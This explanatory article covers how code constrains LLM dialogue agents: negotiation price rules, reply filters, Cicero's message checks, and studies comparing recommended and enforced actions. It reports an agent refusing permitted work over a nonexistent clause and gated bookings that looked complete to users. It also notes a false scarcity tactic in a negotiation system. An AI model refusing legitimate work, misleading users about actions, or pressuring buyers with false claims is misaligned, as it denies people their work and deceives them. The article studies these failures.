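- A language model extracts the buyer's price from the conversation, working out figures such as "a 20% discount" step by step.
- A second prompt chooses one of seven actions, including `PROPOSE`, `COUNTER`, `REJECT` and `DEAL`, after considering how the buyer might respond.
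- If the action needs a price, code calculates a lower and an upper bound from the buyer's latest offer and the seller's bottom price. It then draws a price at random between them, favouring those near a chosen centre.
- The language model writes the message, using the action, the price and a randomly chosen persuasive technique.

The full system closed 69.3 per cent of deals, compared with 55.3 per cent for a plain language model. Most of the gain came from reading the buyer's price correctly. Adding only the price extractor to the plain model raised the rate to 68.2 per cent, while adding only the choice of action raised it to 56.1 per cent. Kong and colleagues did not test the random price draw separately.

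Prices also improved, from an average of 4.8 per cent to 15.4 per cent of the way from the seller's bottom price to the listing price. If the television had a bottom price of $192.50, those averages would mean sales at about $196 and $205. Kong and colleagues say a higher score on this measure is better for the buyer, but their formula gives higher scores to higher prices. GPT-4o judged whether each conversation had ended in a deal and at what price, so its errors affect both sets of results.

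Choosing a persuasive technique at random can undo some of the control that the price rule provides. One technique is to offer extra value, such as a gift or free shipping. A seller with a $230 floor could end up offering the item for $230 with free delivery, which costs the seller $20. Another technique is to warn that the item may sell out soon, even if no one else wants it. A developer could remove both techniques from the list, or allow each one only when the seller has approved it.

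Random prices also need a check to keep them from rising during the negotiation. Without one, the system could offer $240 on one turn and $246 on the next. The `min` line in the code above prevents this. The instructions in *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test for negotiating models, also forbid a seller from raising its previous offer. They allow it to accept only bids that meet its reservation price, the lowest it will take.

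*TERMS-Bench* and *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) also use code to control the tested model's simulated bargaining partner. This makes the partner's decisions repeatable, so differences in score come mainly from the model under test. In *E-Commerce Bench*, code makes all of the supplier's decisions about prices, concessions, accepting and walking away, and a language model turns each decision into a chat message. The supplier becomes firmer when the tested agent concedes quickly. The television example showed a similar effect from splitting the difference, but the effect in *E-Commerce Bench* is deliberate, because fast concessions are also a disadvantage when people bargain with each other.

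The supplier's language model might still write the wrong price, so *E-Commerce Bench* rejects an acceptance unless its price is within 0.005 of the offer the code has recorded. If the television seller used the same check, a message offering $220 when the rule had set $230 could not lead to a sale at $220, though the buyer would still have seen the lower price.

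## Making the reply carry out the action

Suppose a rule changes the television seller's action from `agree` to `counter(230)`. A generator whose input includes the buyer's offer of $225 may still write "225 works for me". The log then shows a successful override, even though the system has promised the buyer a price of $225. Developers can make this less likely by tying the generator's words to the action, and can catch some of the remaining failures by checking each reply before the system sends it.

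### Four ways to tie words to an action

| Method | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | The exact words, apart from the values in the gaps | A wrong value, or wording that doesn't fit the conversation | One wording per template |
| Retrieved sentence | A person once wrote the sentence, and it has the right label | A wrong label, or details left over from the old conversation | As many wordings as there are stored sentences |
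| Generation from an act label | Nothing, though the reply is more likely to perform the act | The model ignores the label or adds something to it | New sentences each time |
| Plain instruction | Nothing | The same failures, and the model may misread the instruction | New sentences each time, in any style the prompt requests |

Templates suit loan terms and crisis messages, but they become repetitive in longer conversations. In *End-to-End Trainable Non-Collaborative Dialog System*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2020) warn that rigid templates make users lose interest. A developer can write ten templates for `counter` and rotate them, but someone has to check all ten.

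Retrieving stored sentences gives more varied replies with less writing, but a stored sentence can include an unwanted promise, as when the bargaining system offered free delivery.

The developer trains the model to generate from a label by putting a marker for the act in front of each reply in the training data. The model learns which words tend to follow each marker in each kind of conversation. In use, the program supplies the marker, so a rule can change it before the model generates the reply. Li and colleagues call this a soft constraint, because the model can still generate a sentence that doesn't match the marker.

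Giving a language model a plain instruction requires no training. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) prompts a model with one or more counselling strategies, their definitions and the client's last message, and instructs it to write a single turn based on those strategies. *PsyProbe* (2026) adds a written plan for each act. The plan for an open question might set a goal of exploring how a problem affects the user's daily life, list the points to cover and specify an empathic tone. For the television, the instruction could be to ask for $230, refuse $225 and offer nothing else.

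### How often models follow the action

In *Policy-Driven Neural Response Generation for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Systems* (2020), Hedayatnia, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues measured how well generation from labels works in open-ended chat. They gave GPT, an early language model, a plan for each sentence of its reply, naming an act and sometimes a fact to include. In one example, the other speaker asks whether the system plays golf, and the plan calls for a statement followed by a yes-no question. The model writes that it isn't a huge fan of golf, then asks whether the other person has ever played.

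Hedayatnia and colleagues checked the replies by hand and found that the best version performed 80.6 per cent of the planned acts. A version that wrote sentence by sentence without seeing the acts matched 59.4 per cent of them, probably because most sentences in the data are statements. The best version included the planned fact correctly only 52.1 per cent of the time. For a rule that changes a price, errors in the fact are more worrying than missed acts, since a counteroffer with the wrong price is no use to the seller.

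These figures may be too optimistic for overrides. Hedayatnia and colleagues took the plans from replies that people had written, so each plan suited its conversation. An override often forces an act that the policy gave a low probability, and the training data may contain few examples of that act in similar situations.

Current language models follow instructions much better than GPT did, but recent measurements mostly concern style or general method rather than single acts. *GenCtrl* (2026) asked models for text at a given level of formality. Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones came closer to the requested level. Models often overshot, even when the prompt stated how formal their last attempt was. Given five examples, two 4-billion-parameter models could reach the whole range of levels by the fifth turn. This is useful only if the program can discard the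 first four attempts before the buyer reads them.

*Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (2025) compared prompts for a counselling model. The model used techniques from a theory of behaviour change most when given the fullest prompt, which included a persona, counselling knowledge, the theory and examples. Its 27 replies to that prompt contained open questions and reflections about as often as those of two human counsellors, and affirmations more often. The comparison shows that a prompt can change how often a model uses each technique, but it does not measure whether the model uses a particular technique on the turn when a rule requires it.

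Measuring that also requires a reliable labeller. *ECO Decoding* (2025), which tests ways of steering a model towards an act during generation, scores the replies with a classifier that is 80.6 per cent accurate, so even a generator that always performed the requested act would score only about 81 per cent. Counselling strategies are harder to label. In *CAMI* (2025), GPT-4o labelled 53.6 per cent of counsellors' strategies correctly on one dataset and 47.2 per cent on another. A smaller model trained for the task reached 56.2 per cent, and a further refinement reached 72.8 per cent. Coarser labels are easier, and *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025) has GPT-4o sort counsellor utterances into five categories, such as question, reflection and inconsistent with the method.

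### Checking replies before sending them

A filter works in four steps:

1. The generator writes several replies to the same message.
2. A program labels each reply with its act and details, or tests the text directly.
3. The program rejects every reply that breaks a rule.
4. It sends one of the survivors, chosen at random or by a score.

A direct test for `counter(230)` might require the number 230 and forbid any other dollar amount. This would reject a good reply such as "I can't do $225, but $230 works", though that does little harm if another candidate can take its place. Like any check on the price alone, the test would still not detect a promise of free delivery.

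When the test depends on a labeller, the kind of error that matters depends on the rule. A prohibition fails when the labeller misses a forbidden act, while a requirement, such as a disclosure, fails when the labeller reports the required act in a reply that lacks it. The language-model classifier in *CONFETTI* rarely misses an act but often reports acts that are not there. A labeller with those errors would be dangerous for a required disclosure but tolerable for a prohibition, although it would reject many good replies.

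Sometimes no reply survives. If each candidate passes with probability q, and the candidates are independent, the chance that all n fail is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If each candidate reply independently has a probability q = 0.4 of carrying out the action, the chance that none does is about 8 per cent for five candidates and 0.6 per cent for ten. In practice the candidates are not independent. For example, if the model treats the buyer's $225 offer as agreed, all ten replies may accept it. The program therefore needs a limit on attempts and a fallback.

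For the television, the best fallback is a template for `counter(230)`, which is dull but correct. If no template fits, the system can pass the conversation to a person. Sending the least bad rejected reply is reasonable when the rule concerns tone, but it would defeat the purpose of a price limit.

### An anti-scam system with a filter

Li and colleagues built MISSA, a system that keeps scammers talking and tries to collect their names, addresses and phone numbers. They trained it on conversations in which one paid worker posed as an Amazon agent and asked another for card details. MISSA writes a marker for an intent, such as `elicitation` or `refusal`, then a sentence that matches that intent, and repeats this until the reply is complete.

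The marker does not specify which detail the sentence asks for. A rule that blocked `elicitation` would stop MISSA from asking for a phone number it already had, but also from asking for an address it still needed. MISSA therefore samples several complete replies, labels each sentence with an intent and one of 13 types of detail, and rejects unsuitable replies, including any that ask for information the scammer has already given.

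Fifteen student volunteers posed as scammers and held 225 conversations, 45 with each of five systems. The volunteers rated each system, and Li and colleagues counted how many of the three kinds of personal detail it obtained. The table compares the full system with two reduced versions.

| Version | Perplexity | Fluency | Engagement | Turns | Details obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 21.07 | 4.18 | 3.69 | 14.9 | 1.294 |
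| Without the filter | 30.54 | 3.60 | 2.87 | 9.9 | 1.000 |
| Without intent markers | 24.46 | 3.78 | 3.78 | 14.8 | 1.341 |

The filter appears to help a great deal, but the perplexity figures cast doubt on the comparison. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts human-written text, and lower is better. It depends on the probabilities the model gives to words, which do not change when a program later rejects some finished replies, so the first two versions should have the same perplexity. They differ both here and on a second dataset, about persuading people to give to charity (19.91 and 24.00).

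The version without the filter probably differed in some other way too, perhaps because it came from a separate training run. A weaker language model would write less fluent replies and bore the volunteers, so the gain of 0.82 in engagement may come partly from the filter and partly from a better model. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues would have had to test the same trained model with the filter on and off.

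They conclude that both the filter and the intent markers are essential. The markers did go with higher fluency, but the version without them scored slightly higher on engagement and obtained slightly more details. The difference in details is about two over 45 conversations, which is too small to show that the markers did harm. (Neither 1.294 nor 1.341 can be an average of 45 whole numbers, so some conversations may be missing from the count.)

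### What an 84 per cent labeller means for the rule

MISSA's intent labeller was right 84 per cent of the time. If 20 of every 100 candidate replies ask for something the scammer has already given, and the filter classifies 84 per cent of both good and bad replies correctly, it rejects about 17 of the 20 bad replies and 13 of the 80 good ones. About 70 replies remain, of which 3 are bad, so the share of bad replies falls from 20 to about 4.5 per cent. Over ten turns, the chance of at least one repeated question falls from 89 to 37 per cent.

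The rule also needs the type of detail, and the labeller for that was right only 77 per cent of the time. If the errors in the two labels are unrelated, both labels are correct on about 65 per cent of sentences. If the filter were right only that often, about 12 per cent of the replies it let through would break the rule.

Sampling more replies does not correct a labeller that always misses the same phrasing, and the labels themselves cause some of the difficulty. In one sample conversation, the scammer's request, "May I please have you verify a few pieces of account information", is labelled `yes_no_question`, not `elicitation`. If MISSA repeated a request in that form, a rule that checked only for `elicitation` would miss it even with a perfect labeller.

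Some rules can work without the intent labels. In one test conversation, MISSA asks why the scammer needs a card number, then gives one. The number was fictitious, so this did no harm, but a bank would want to prevent it. MISSA's model writes a placeholder where such a value belongs, and code fills it in. A rule could stop the code from filling in card numbers, whatever intent the labeller assigned to the sentence.

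### Cicero's planned moves

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a program that uses a more detailed form of control. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private messages and then reveal their moves at the same time. Cicero played 40 online games against people and ranked in the top 10 per cent of players who had played more than one game. A planner chooses a move for Cicero and one for the player it is addressing, and a language model writes a message to fit both. If the plan moves a unit from London to the North Sea, the message might be "Okay, I'll move to North Sea then."

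The planned moves in Cicero work like a dialogue act with arguments. People can read them, and a program can change them before the model writes anything. Cicero sets them with a planning algorithm, but a hand-written rule could set them instead.

To train the model, the team had to assign moves as labels to almost 13 million messages from human games. The moves that players eventually made were poor labels, because players lie and change their minds. According to *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), the team instead trained a second model to predict moves from conversations, after removing the 5 per cent of turns most likely to contain lies. To label a message, they showed this model the conversation up to that point and added invented messages in which both players said they had entered their orders. The model then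 predicted the moves as if the two had just agreed.

The simplest version of this method recovered the right orders 77 per cent of the time on 194 messages the team had labelled by hand. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy messages raised this to 87 per cent, adding the invented messages raised it to 93 per cent, and removing the likely lies raised it to 97 per cent.

Experts then judged Cicero's unfiltered messages in 126 situations. They found 92.9 per cent consistent with the plan, compared with 83.3 per cent for a version that was given the board but not the plan. The second version's high score shows that the test was easy, since a vague message contradicts no plan. The experts co-wrote the paper, although they didn't know which model had written each message.

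Planned moves caused problems when they included an attack on the player Cicero was writing to. People rarely admit to such plans, so the model had few examples to learn from. An honest message could also warn the victim.

### What Cicero's filters removed

| Filter | Type | What it rejects | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense check | Learned | Messages that resemble deliberately corrupted ones | 52.8% in live games |
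| Plan check | Learned | Messages that make Cicero's planned move seem less likely | 18.8% in live games |
| Value check | Learned models and planning | The three worst of eight candidates, when the choice matters | Applied about 15% of the time |
| Short messages | Hand-written | Messages under 20 characters that open a turn's conversation or follow another short one | 10.0% of a sample |
| Repetition | Hand-written | Exact repeats within a turn | 3.8% of a sample |
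| Formatting and private data | Hand-written | Web links, email addresses, common names and similar faults | 1.1% of a sample |
| Ungrounded topics | Hand-written | About 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game" | 0.8% of a sample |
| Offensive language | Hand-written | Listed words and phrases | 0.3% of a sample |

The hand-written checks removed about 15 per cent of a sample of 1,330 raw messages. Apart from the word lists, which can miss new phrasings, the checks work exactly as written. They can still block a good message, such as a plain "Yes, I agree" at the start of a turn.

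The nonsense check uses 16 classifiers and rejects a message if any of them gives it too high a score. To train them, Brown and colleagues corrupted real messages, for example by swapping place names or hiding half the words and having a model guess them. They also trained separate classifiers on errors with numbers and negation.

This check caught 90.2 per cent of the nonsense in the 1,448 messages used to tune it, but rejected 63.2 per cent of all the messages. These figures imply that about 600 of the roughly 915 rejected messages, or two in three, were sensible. Cicero could work with this rejection rate because it only had to generate another message, and it needed an average of 2.7 attempts for each one that passed. Filtering had little effect on the length of longer messages, though it could have favoured short, bland ones. The median length fell by 7.3 per cent overall, but by only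 1.7 per cent among messages of at least 30 characters.

The plan check estimates the probability of Cicero's planned move before and after the message, and rejects the message if the probability drops by more than 0.005. Brown and colleagues set this threshold using 1,013 messages, only 20 of which contradicted the plan. The check caught 13 of those (65 per cent) and also rejected about 240 of the rest (24 per cent). Contradictions made up 2.0 per cent of all the messages and 0.9 per cent of those that passed. With so few examples, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 43 to 82 per cent, and it may be lower on messages that weren't used to set the threshold. Cicero sent about 130 messages per game, so a rate of 0.9 per cent would leave roughly one contradiction per game.

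A Diplomacy expert reviewed five games that Cicero played against itself and found that most messages the plan check rejected were not clear contradictions. But many were poor or generic, and the expert thought the conversations were better without them.

The value check was meant to stop Cicero from revealing an attack. It estimates how the other player would respond to each of eight messages and how well Cicero's planned move would then do. It removes only the three lowest-scoring messages, so it always leaves something to send. When experts compared a kept message with a rejected one and had a preference, they chose the kept message 62 per cent of the time.

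### Errors that remained

Brown and colleagues compared Cicero with and without the nonsense check in simulated games. Against six programs that imitated human players, Cicero scored 32.0 per cent with the check and 35.8 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They found that these opponents responded to the number of messages but hardly at all to their content, and turning off the check let Cicero send more messages. The result is therefore weak evidence about games with people, who are more likely to notice nonsense.

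Bakhtin and colleagues report that Cicero still sometimes misdescribed the board, contradicted its plans or gave poor strategic advice. The planned moves also could not control whether Cicero asked a question, explained itself or withheld information.

In one test game, Cicero played Austria and asked Italy to move an army to Venice. Later in the conversation, Cicero said it was not a fan of that move, and Italy replied that Cicero had suggested it. Cicero revises its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, so a message can match the current plan and still contradict an earlier one. To catch such errors, a rule would need a record of Cicero's earlier proposals, just as the television seller's price rule needs the seller's last offer.

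## Recommending an action or enforcing it

A program that keeps a record of a conversation can use that record to influence a language model in three ways. Suppose a shop's agent has already refunded a customer, who now asks about the money again. The program can show the model that the refund went out on Monday. It can recommend an action, such as giving the customer the reference number. Or it can block a second call to the refund tool. Only blocking the call is certain to prevent a second refund, but it doesn't help a customer whose refund the agent forgot to issue.

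### AnyTOD, a program that only recommends

Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *ANYTOD*, describe a system from Google Research that can take on a new task without new training dialogues. The developer describes the task's details and actions in plain English and writes a program that recommends what to do next. Each turn has three steps:

1. A language model reads the conversation and the descriptions, then lists the details the user has given and the actions each side has taken.
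2. The program uses this list to recommend one or more actions. If a user wants to fly to Dubai but has not named a departure city, it can recommend both searching for flights and asking for the city.
3. The model reads the recommendations, chooses an action and writes the reply. It may choose an action that the program did not recommend.

Zhao and colleagues gave the model this freedom because real conversations often depart from the written procedure.

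Tests of the system used STARv2, a set of conversations covering 24 tasks in 13 domains, and models of 250 million and 11 billion parameters. In one test, the models trained on 80 per cent of the conversations from every task, and in the other they had no training data from the domain they were tested on. The table shows how often each model chose the same action as the recorded system.

| Version | Familiar tasks | New domain |
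|---|---|---|
| Small model, no program | 73.7% | 56.1% |
| Small model with program | 71.6% | 61.6% |
| Large model, no program | 75.7% | 62.3% |
| Large model with program | 73.8% | 68.0% |
| Large model with program and older descriptions | 70.7% | 60.9% |

The program lowered accuracy on familiar tasks by about two points. Zhao and colleagues say that training on recorded actions removes the need for guidance, which explains why the program did not help but does not account for the drop in accuracy.

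Wrong recommendations may explain part of the loss. The large model identified the user's actions correctly on 75.9 per cent of turns with the program and 78.3 per cent without it, so the program sometimes used a less accurate record of those actions. But the small model identified them slightly better with the program and still chose worse actions. Another likely cause is that the models learned to follow the written procedure where the recorded speakers had not. The scoring would then mark a correct action as an error, as may have happened with the mask in Hybrid Code Networks.

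In a new domain, the model has no examples of the procedure, so the program supplies information the model lacks. However, the large model with the older descriptions did worse than the model without a program. Many of those descriptions were sample sentences. The one for a user naming a city was "[CITY]", which Zhao and colleagues replaced with "user is informing city". With the older descriptions, the large model identified the user's actions on only 58.9 per cent of turns, compared with 65.9 per cent for the model without a program, and the program based its recommendations on those mistakes.

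The same pattern appears in SGD, a set of simulated conversations. With a program, the large model's F1 for system actions fell from 92.1 to 91.3 on familiar services but rose from 87.2 to 88.9 on new ones.

Some tasks needed more than a list of which action follows which. A bank customer could log in with a name, account number and PIN, or with a name, date of birth and two security answers. When Zhao and colleagues wrote special code for this, the F1 on bank tasks rose from 53.1 to 65.0 for a large model that had also trained on SGD. Their code for a trivia game raised that model's F1 from 81.1 to 86.3, although it only checks whether the right answer appears somewhere in the user's message, so it would accept "I know it isn't Paris" if the answer were Paris.

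The model can ignore the program, but it learned during training to depend on it. When Zhao and colleagues removed the recommendations after training, the large model's F1 in new domains fell from 68.0 to 39.3, far below the 62.3 of a model trained without them. Deliberately wrong recommendations reduced it to 35.0. A developer therefore can't count on the model to ignore a faulty program. The dependence was much weaker on ABCD, a set of customer-service conversations with similar procedures, where giving the large model the wrong program 80 per cent of the time reduced its accuracy only from 67.0 to 65.9 per cent.

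Zhao and colleagues also describe AnyTOD's results on MultiWOZ as comparable to those of systems trained on that benchmark, but this is too generous. AnyTOD met the benchmark's standard for success in 24.4 per cent of dialogues, while the two trained systems met it in 67.1 and 78.0 per cent.

### Rules with learned weights

A rule can also recommend an action by adding to its score. In *A hybrid approach to dialogue management based on probabilistic rules* (Lison, 2015), the developer writes if-then rules and the program learns their weights from data. One rule might add θ points to asking for confirmation when the system is unsure what the user wants. The system adds up the points from all the rules that apply and takes the action with the highest total. The larger a rule's weight, the closer it comes to enforcing its action, though other rules can still outweigh it.

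Lison tested this design with 37 people who gave instructions to a robot. It did better than a purely hand-written system and a purely statistical one on a range of measures. The test was small and predates language-model agents, but the developer can read how strong a learned weight is, which isn't possible with a recommendation in a prompt.

### One record used in four ways

A fair comparison between recommending and enforcing must use the same agent, task and rules. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, did this with an agent that works through a purchasing project. In the opening brief, the user lists the steps, such as requesting quotes and choosing a vendor, and states which must come first. The user also tells the agent to perform each step once unless explicitly ordered to repeat it.

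Over 44 turns, the user asks for steps out of order and changes the plan midway. Every conversation includes requests for steps that are not ready, new requests for finished steps, a question about a cancelled step and one real instruction to redo something.

The program's record gives each step one of four statuses:

- `CANCELLED` if the user has dropped the step.
- `DONE` if the program has a valid receipt for it.
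- `BLOCKED` if an earlier step that it depends on is unfinished.
- `TODO` if the agent may perform it now.

The record also shows when the user has authorised a redo. Each request comes with a new work-order number. To perform a step, the agent writes a booking line with the step's code and that number, such as `ref RC-4808/#W1941`. This line is the receipt. If the agent only says it has finished a step, the record does not change.

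The program also has to identify which step the user means. A separate call to the same language model, the matcher, receives the list of steps and the user's message. It returns one step or none, and indicates whether the user explicitly ordered a redo. With the study's standard wordings, it identified the right step at least 99.7 per cent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then compared four ways of using the record:

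- With the transcript alone, the agent has only the brief and the conversation.
- With a checklist, the program adds the correct status of every step to each user message.
- With a directive, the program adds one instruction about the requested step, such as an order not to repeat it.
- With a gate, the program gives the same directive and also refuses any booking that the record forbids.

### The repeated request

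In one conversation, the agent obtained an insurance certificate on turn 15 and booked it under work order #W1941. On turn 20, the user asked for the delivery insurance again and gave a new number, #W7375, but did not tell the agent to redo the work. The agent should have confirmed that the certificate was done.

The agent booked the step again when it had only the transcript. With the checklist, it acknowledged that the step was marked as done but booked it anyway. With the directive, it referred to the earlier work order and booked nothing. The agent behind the gate repeated the old receipt, so the gate had nothing to block.

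On turn 37, the user reported a problem with the certificate and told the agent to redo it, so this time the agent did have to book the step again. A simpler rule that allowed each step only once would have wrongly blocked the booking.

### How much each method helped

A conversation counted as a success only if the agent performed every permitted step that the user requested, carried out any authorised redo and booked nothing else. The table shows the success rate of Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with ten-step plans and no reasoning before each turn. The first two result columns come from the same 128 conversations per method, scored in two ways. The last column comes from 50 conversations per method in a version with real tool calls.

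| Method | Main score | Ignoring booking lines inside refusals | Real tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Checklist | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Directive | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Gate | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The main score counts a conversation as failed if the agent makes a single mistake. With the transcript alone, the agent handled 91 per cent of the scored turns correctly, but each conversation had 16 of them, so it completed only 38 per cent of conversations without an error. With the gate, it handled 99.9 per cent of turns correctly.

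The main score also exaggerates the difference between the directive and the gate. The agent sometimes correctly refused a request but included the booking line, which the main score counts as a booking. Ignoring these lines shrinks the gate's lead from 14 points to 8, and the lead is no longer statistically significant. With real tool calls, the lead was 2 points, and the gate never had to block anything.

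The gate helped more with a model that followed directives less reliably. Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller model, succeeded in 68 per cent of conversations with directives and 98 per cent with the gate. In a related test, it followed 85 per cent of the directives not to act. Qwen3-235B followed 95 per cent, and DeepSeek V4 Pro followed all 180.

To find out why the checklist helped less than the directive, Zhang and colleagues returned to 248 turns in which the user mentioned a finished step. They changed only what the program added to the user's message. Qwen3-235B repeated the step in 21 per cent of its replies with no addition, 10 per cent with the checklist and 1 per cent with the directive. When it repeated a step, it had usually checked that the earlier steps were complete, but not whether the requested step was already done. The checklist included that information but, unlike the directive,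 didn't specify what to do about it.

Success also depended on where the program put the directive. It fell from 0.84 to 0.39 when the directive was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. Developers should therefore test a directive where the product will put it.

The agent scored 0.70 with a status list it wrote itself and 0.55 with the program's accurate one. Most of this gap disappears when the scoring ignores booking lines inside refusals, which raises the scores to 0.81 and 0.79.

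The gate used at most about as many tokens as the transcript, even with the extra calls to the matcher, because the agent's replies were shorter. The checklist used about a third more, because a new copy entered the conversation on every turn.

### What reasoning before each turn changes

When Qwen3-235B could reason before each reply, the four success rates became 0.80, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.95. The model noticed many finished steps without help, so the record had fewer mistakes to prevent. The directive and the gate no longer differed significantly. On more tightly linked 15-step plans, the rates were 0.63, 0.88, 0.95 and 0.93, so the checklist still helped when the model had more to track.

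Reasoning helped this much only when the brief included the company's rule that each step should happen once, which a model could not be expected to infer. In an earlier set of ten-step conversations without that rule in the brief, the reasoning model succeeded only 29 per cent of the time with the transcript alone. The timing of the test requests also differed between the two sets, but this had only a small effect in tests without reasoning.

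Reasoning also led the agent to refuse permitted work, a new kind of error that the gate could not correct. On nine occasions, it refused a step because of a nonexistent clause saying that the project had ended.

Stronger models may need less help on this test. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning and the full brief, succeeded in all 32 of its conversations using only the transcript. A gate could not have improved that score, though 32 conversations are too few to show that the model would never repeat a payment.

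### When the record or the matcher is wrong

A gate also enforces the mistakes in its record. When Zhang and colleagues added an average of 0.8 errors per conversation to the record, the gate's success fell from 0.98 to 0.72. With an average of about two errors, it fell to 0.41. The conversation failed in all 12 cases where the only error was a step falsely marked `DONE`, but in none of the 16 where the only error was a missing prerequisite.

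Matching errors had a similar effect. When another model reworded the requests, the matcher's accuracy fell from 100 to about 97.6 per cent. The gate's success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.78, and the directive's from 0.92 to 0.58. The transcript and checklist methods, which do not use the matcher, did about as well as before.

Most of the errors came from one phrase. A user who asked for "the major equipment acquisition" meant the main equipment order, but the matcher chose a different equipment step. The program then reported to the agent that this step was finished or blocked, so the agent skipped work it still had to do. When given only the transcript, the same model interpreted the phrase correctly. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing which step the program has matched, and asking the user when it finds no match.

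The gate can also mislead the user. In tests, it reported a refused booking to the agent only on the next turn, after the user had seen the agent's reply. With the smaller model, 70 of 86 refused bookings looked complete to the user. Returning the refusal to the agent before the user saw the reply reduced this to 0 of 89 without lowering the success rate.

### Where enforcement helped and where it hurt

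Zhang and colleagues also built a gate from the written policy for τ²-bench's airline tasks. The gate raised Qwen3-235B's success rate on a single attempt from 0.39 to 0.54. The share of conversations with a wrong change to the airline's data fell from 54 to 35 per cent. No change that broke a compiled rule went through, so the remaining wrong changes must have been ones that the rules allowed but the task did not call for.

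Most of the improvement may not have required refusal. Showing the agent the relevant facts gave a success rate of 0.52, and giving it a warning it could override gave 0.49. The gate's gain is also imprecisely estimated, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 26 points. The gate changed nothing for Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely tried to break the policy. It could have caught an error in only 3.5 per cent of that model's conversations.

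PM-Bench tests whether an agent remembers to act when something in a later message calls for it. For example, an agent might have to mention a lease the next time a friend talks about moving. If the friend then writes that she is looking at flats in Leeds, the program has an exact record of the reminder but must still determine whether this message is the right moment to give it.

Here the large model did best when the program only showed it the record, scoring 0.77, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 with gates. The smaller model scored 0.72 with either the checklist or the directive, 0.63 with the transcript, and 0.55 with a gate that enforced the matcher's judgement. That gate blocked about 22 choices per run, 17 of which were right. With a gate that checked only the record, the smaller model scored 0.66, but that gate had little to block because the benchmark already removes finished tasks from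 the agent's options.

A gate is therefore worth adding when the agent often breaks a rule and the program can reliably detect the violation. When the program has to interpret free text, it is usually safer to show the model the record or recommend an action, unless a missed violation would do much more harm than a wrongful refusal.

### Why refusal cannot fix an omission

A gate cannot check a call that the agent leaves out. Zhang and colleagues illustrated this with a script that tried to book every step the user mentioned. Behind a gate with a correct record, the script succeeded every time because the gate removed each wrong booking. An agent that booked nothing would fail every conversation without ever breaking a rule.

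The distinction between recommending an action and enforcing it has been related to older work on security monitors. A monitor that can only block actions can prevent forbidden ones. To ensure that a required action happens, a monitor must also be able to insert actions.

Blocking other actions until the required one has happened, as with the loan terms discussed earlier, does not guarantee that the agent will take the required action. The agent may never send the terms, and so never issue the loan.

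When Zhang and colleagues moved the directives for Qwen3.6-35B into the system prompt, the model often failed to act on them. On 15-step plans, success with the gate fell from 0.97 to 0.26. The gate still blocked 70 forbidden bookings, but the agent did not make the required ones.

The gate can cause omissions too. Across ten sets of conversations with Qwen3-235B, the agent left out 68 steps it should have performed. In 35 cases, the program had wrongly marked the step as blocked. In 17 the agent declined to act, and in 16 it wrote the wrong code or work-order number.

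### Working out which actions are still owed

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes an in-car assistant for which a language model translates the car maker's written policy into rules that code can run. The code checks each draft of the agent's reply and tool calls before the driver hears anything or the car acts. It then computes any missing actions and sends them back to the agent's model.

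One rule says that when the agent turns on the air conditioning, it must also close any window that is more than 20 per cent open. Suppose the driver's window is 25 per cent open, the passenger's is fully open, and the rear windows are at 0 and 10 per cent. A request for air conditioning then goes as follows:

1. The agent drafts `set_air_conditioning(on)`, which triggers the rule.
2. The code takes the latest window readings and applies any changes the draft would make. The draft does not move the windows, so the readings stay the same.
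3. Two windows are above the limit. The code fills in `open_close_window(DRIVER, 0)` and `open_close_window(PASSENGER, 0)`.
4. It removes any calls that the agent has already made or included in the draft. There are none, so the agent still owes both.
5. It returns the two calls to the agent with the readings that justify them.
6. The agent adds them to the draft. The code checks again, finds that every window would now be within the limit, and releases the draft.

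If the agent had not read the window positions, another check would have made it read them first. Simulating the draft also catches violations the draft itself would create. If the agent proposed turning on the air conditioning and opening every window to 50 per cent, the code would require it to close all four.

This is a detailed recommendation but not a guarantee, because the agent has to add the calls itself. The code limits the number of revisions. If errors remain after the last one, the agent revises once more and the system releases the result without checking it again. To avoid an endless loop, the code stops requiring actions that the agent has already removed from a draft. A developer who needs certainty could have the code close the windows itself, or add a gate that keeps the air conditioning off until they are closed.

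Bouchekir and colleagues entered the system, which used Claude Opus 4.8, in CAR-bench, a competition for in-car assistants. It attempted 30 hidden tasks three times each. It succeeded on all three attempts in 53.3 per cent of tasks, one task more than the organisers' baseline (50.0 per cent), and at least once in 80.0 per cent, compared with 66.7 per cent for the baseline. The team did not report testing the same agent without the code for owed actions, so the effect of that code is unknown.

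The system used 362,000 tokens per attempt, compared with 82,000 for the baseline. It took 19.2 seconds per turn, compared with 3.2, and a driver would notice that delay. Checking every draft with several language-model calls is hard to justify for one more task in 30. However, the rule about windows needs only a little arithmetic and could run without the rest of the system.

### Soteria's plans and refusals

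Soteria (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) makes the agent plan the whole task before it calls any tools. The plan is a flow chart in a small programming language. A program called Dafny checks that every path through it obeys the rules and cannot get stuck. If the check fails, the agent receives the reason and can try again up to eight times.

For example, an airline may require that, before cancelling a reservation, the agent check that the passenger has not yet flown. If the plan goes straight from checking the booking's age to cancelling, Soteria rejects it before the agent can act on it. Soteria can also catch omissions, because every path on which the rules require an action must include that action.

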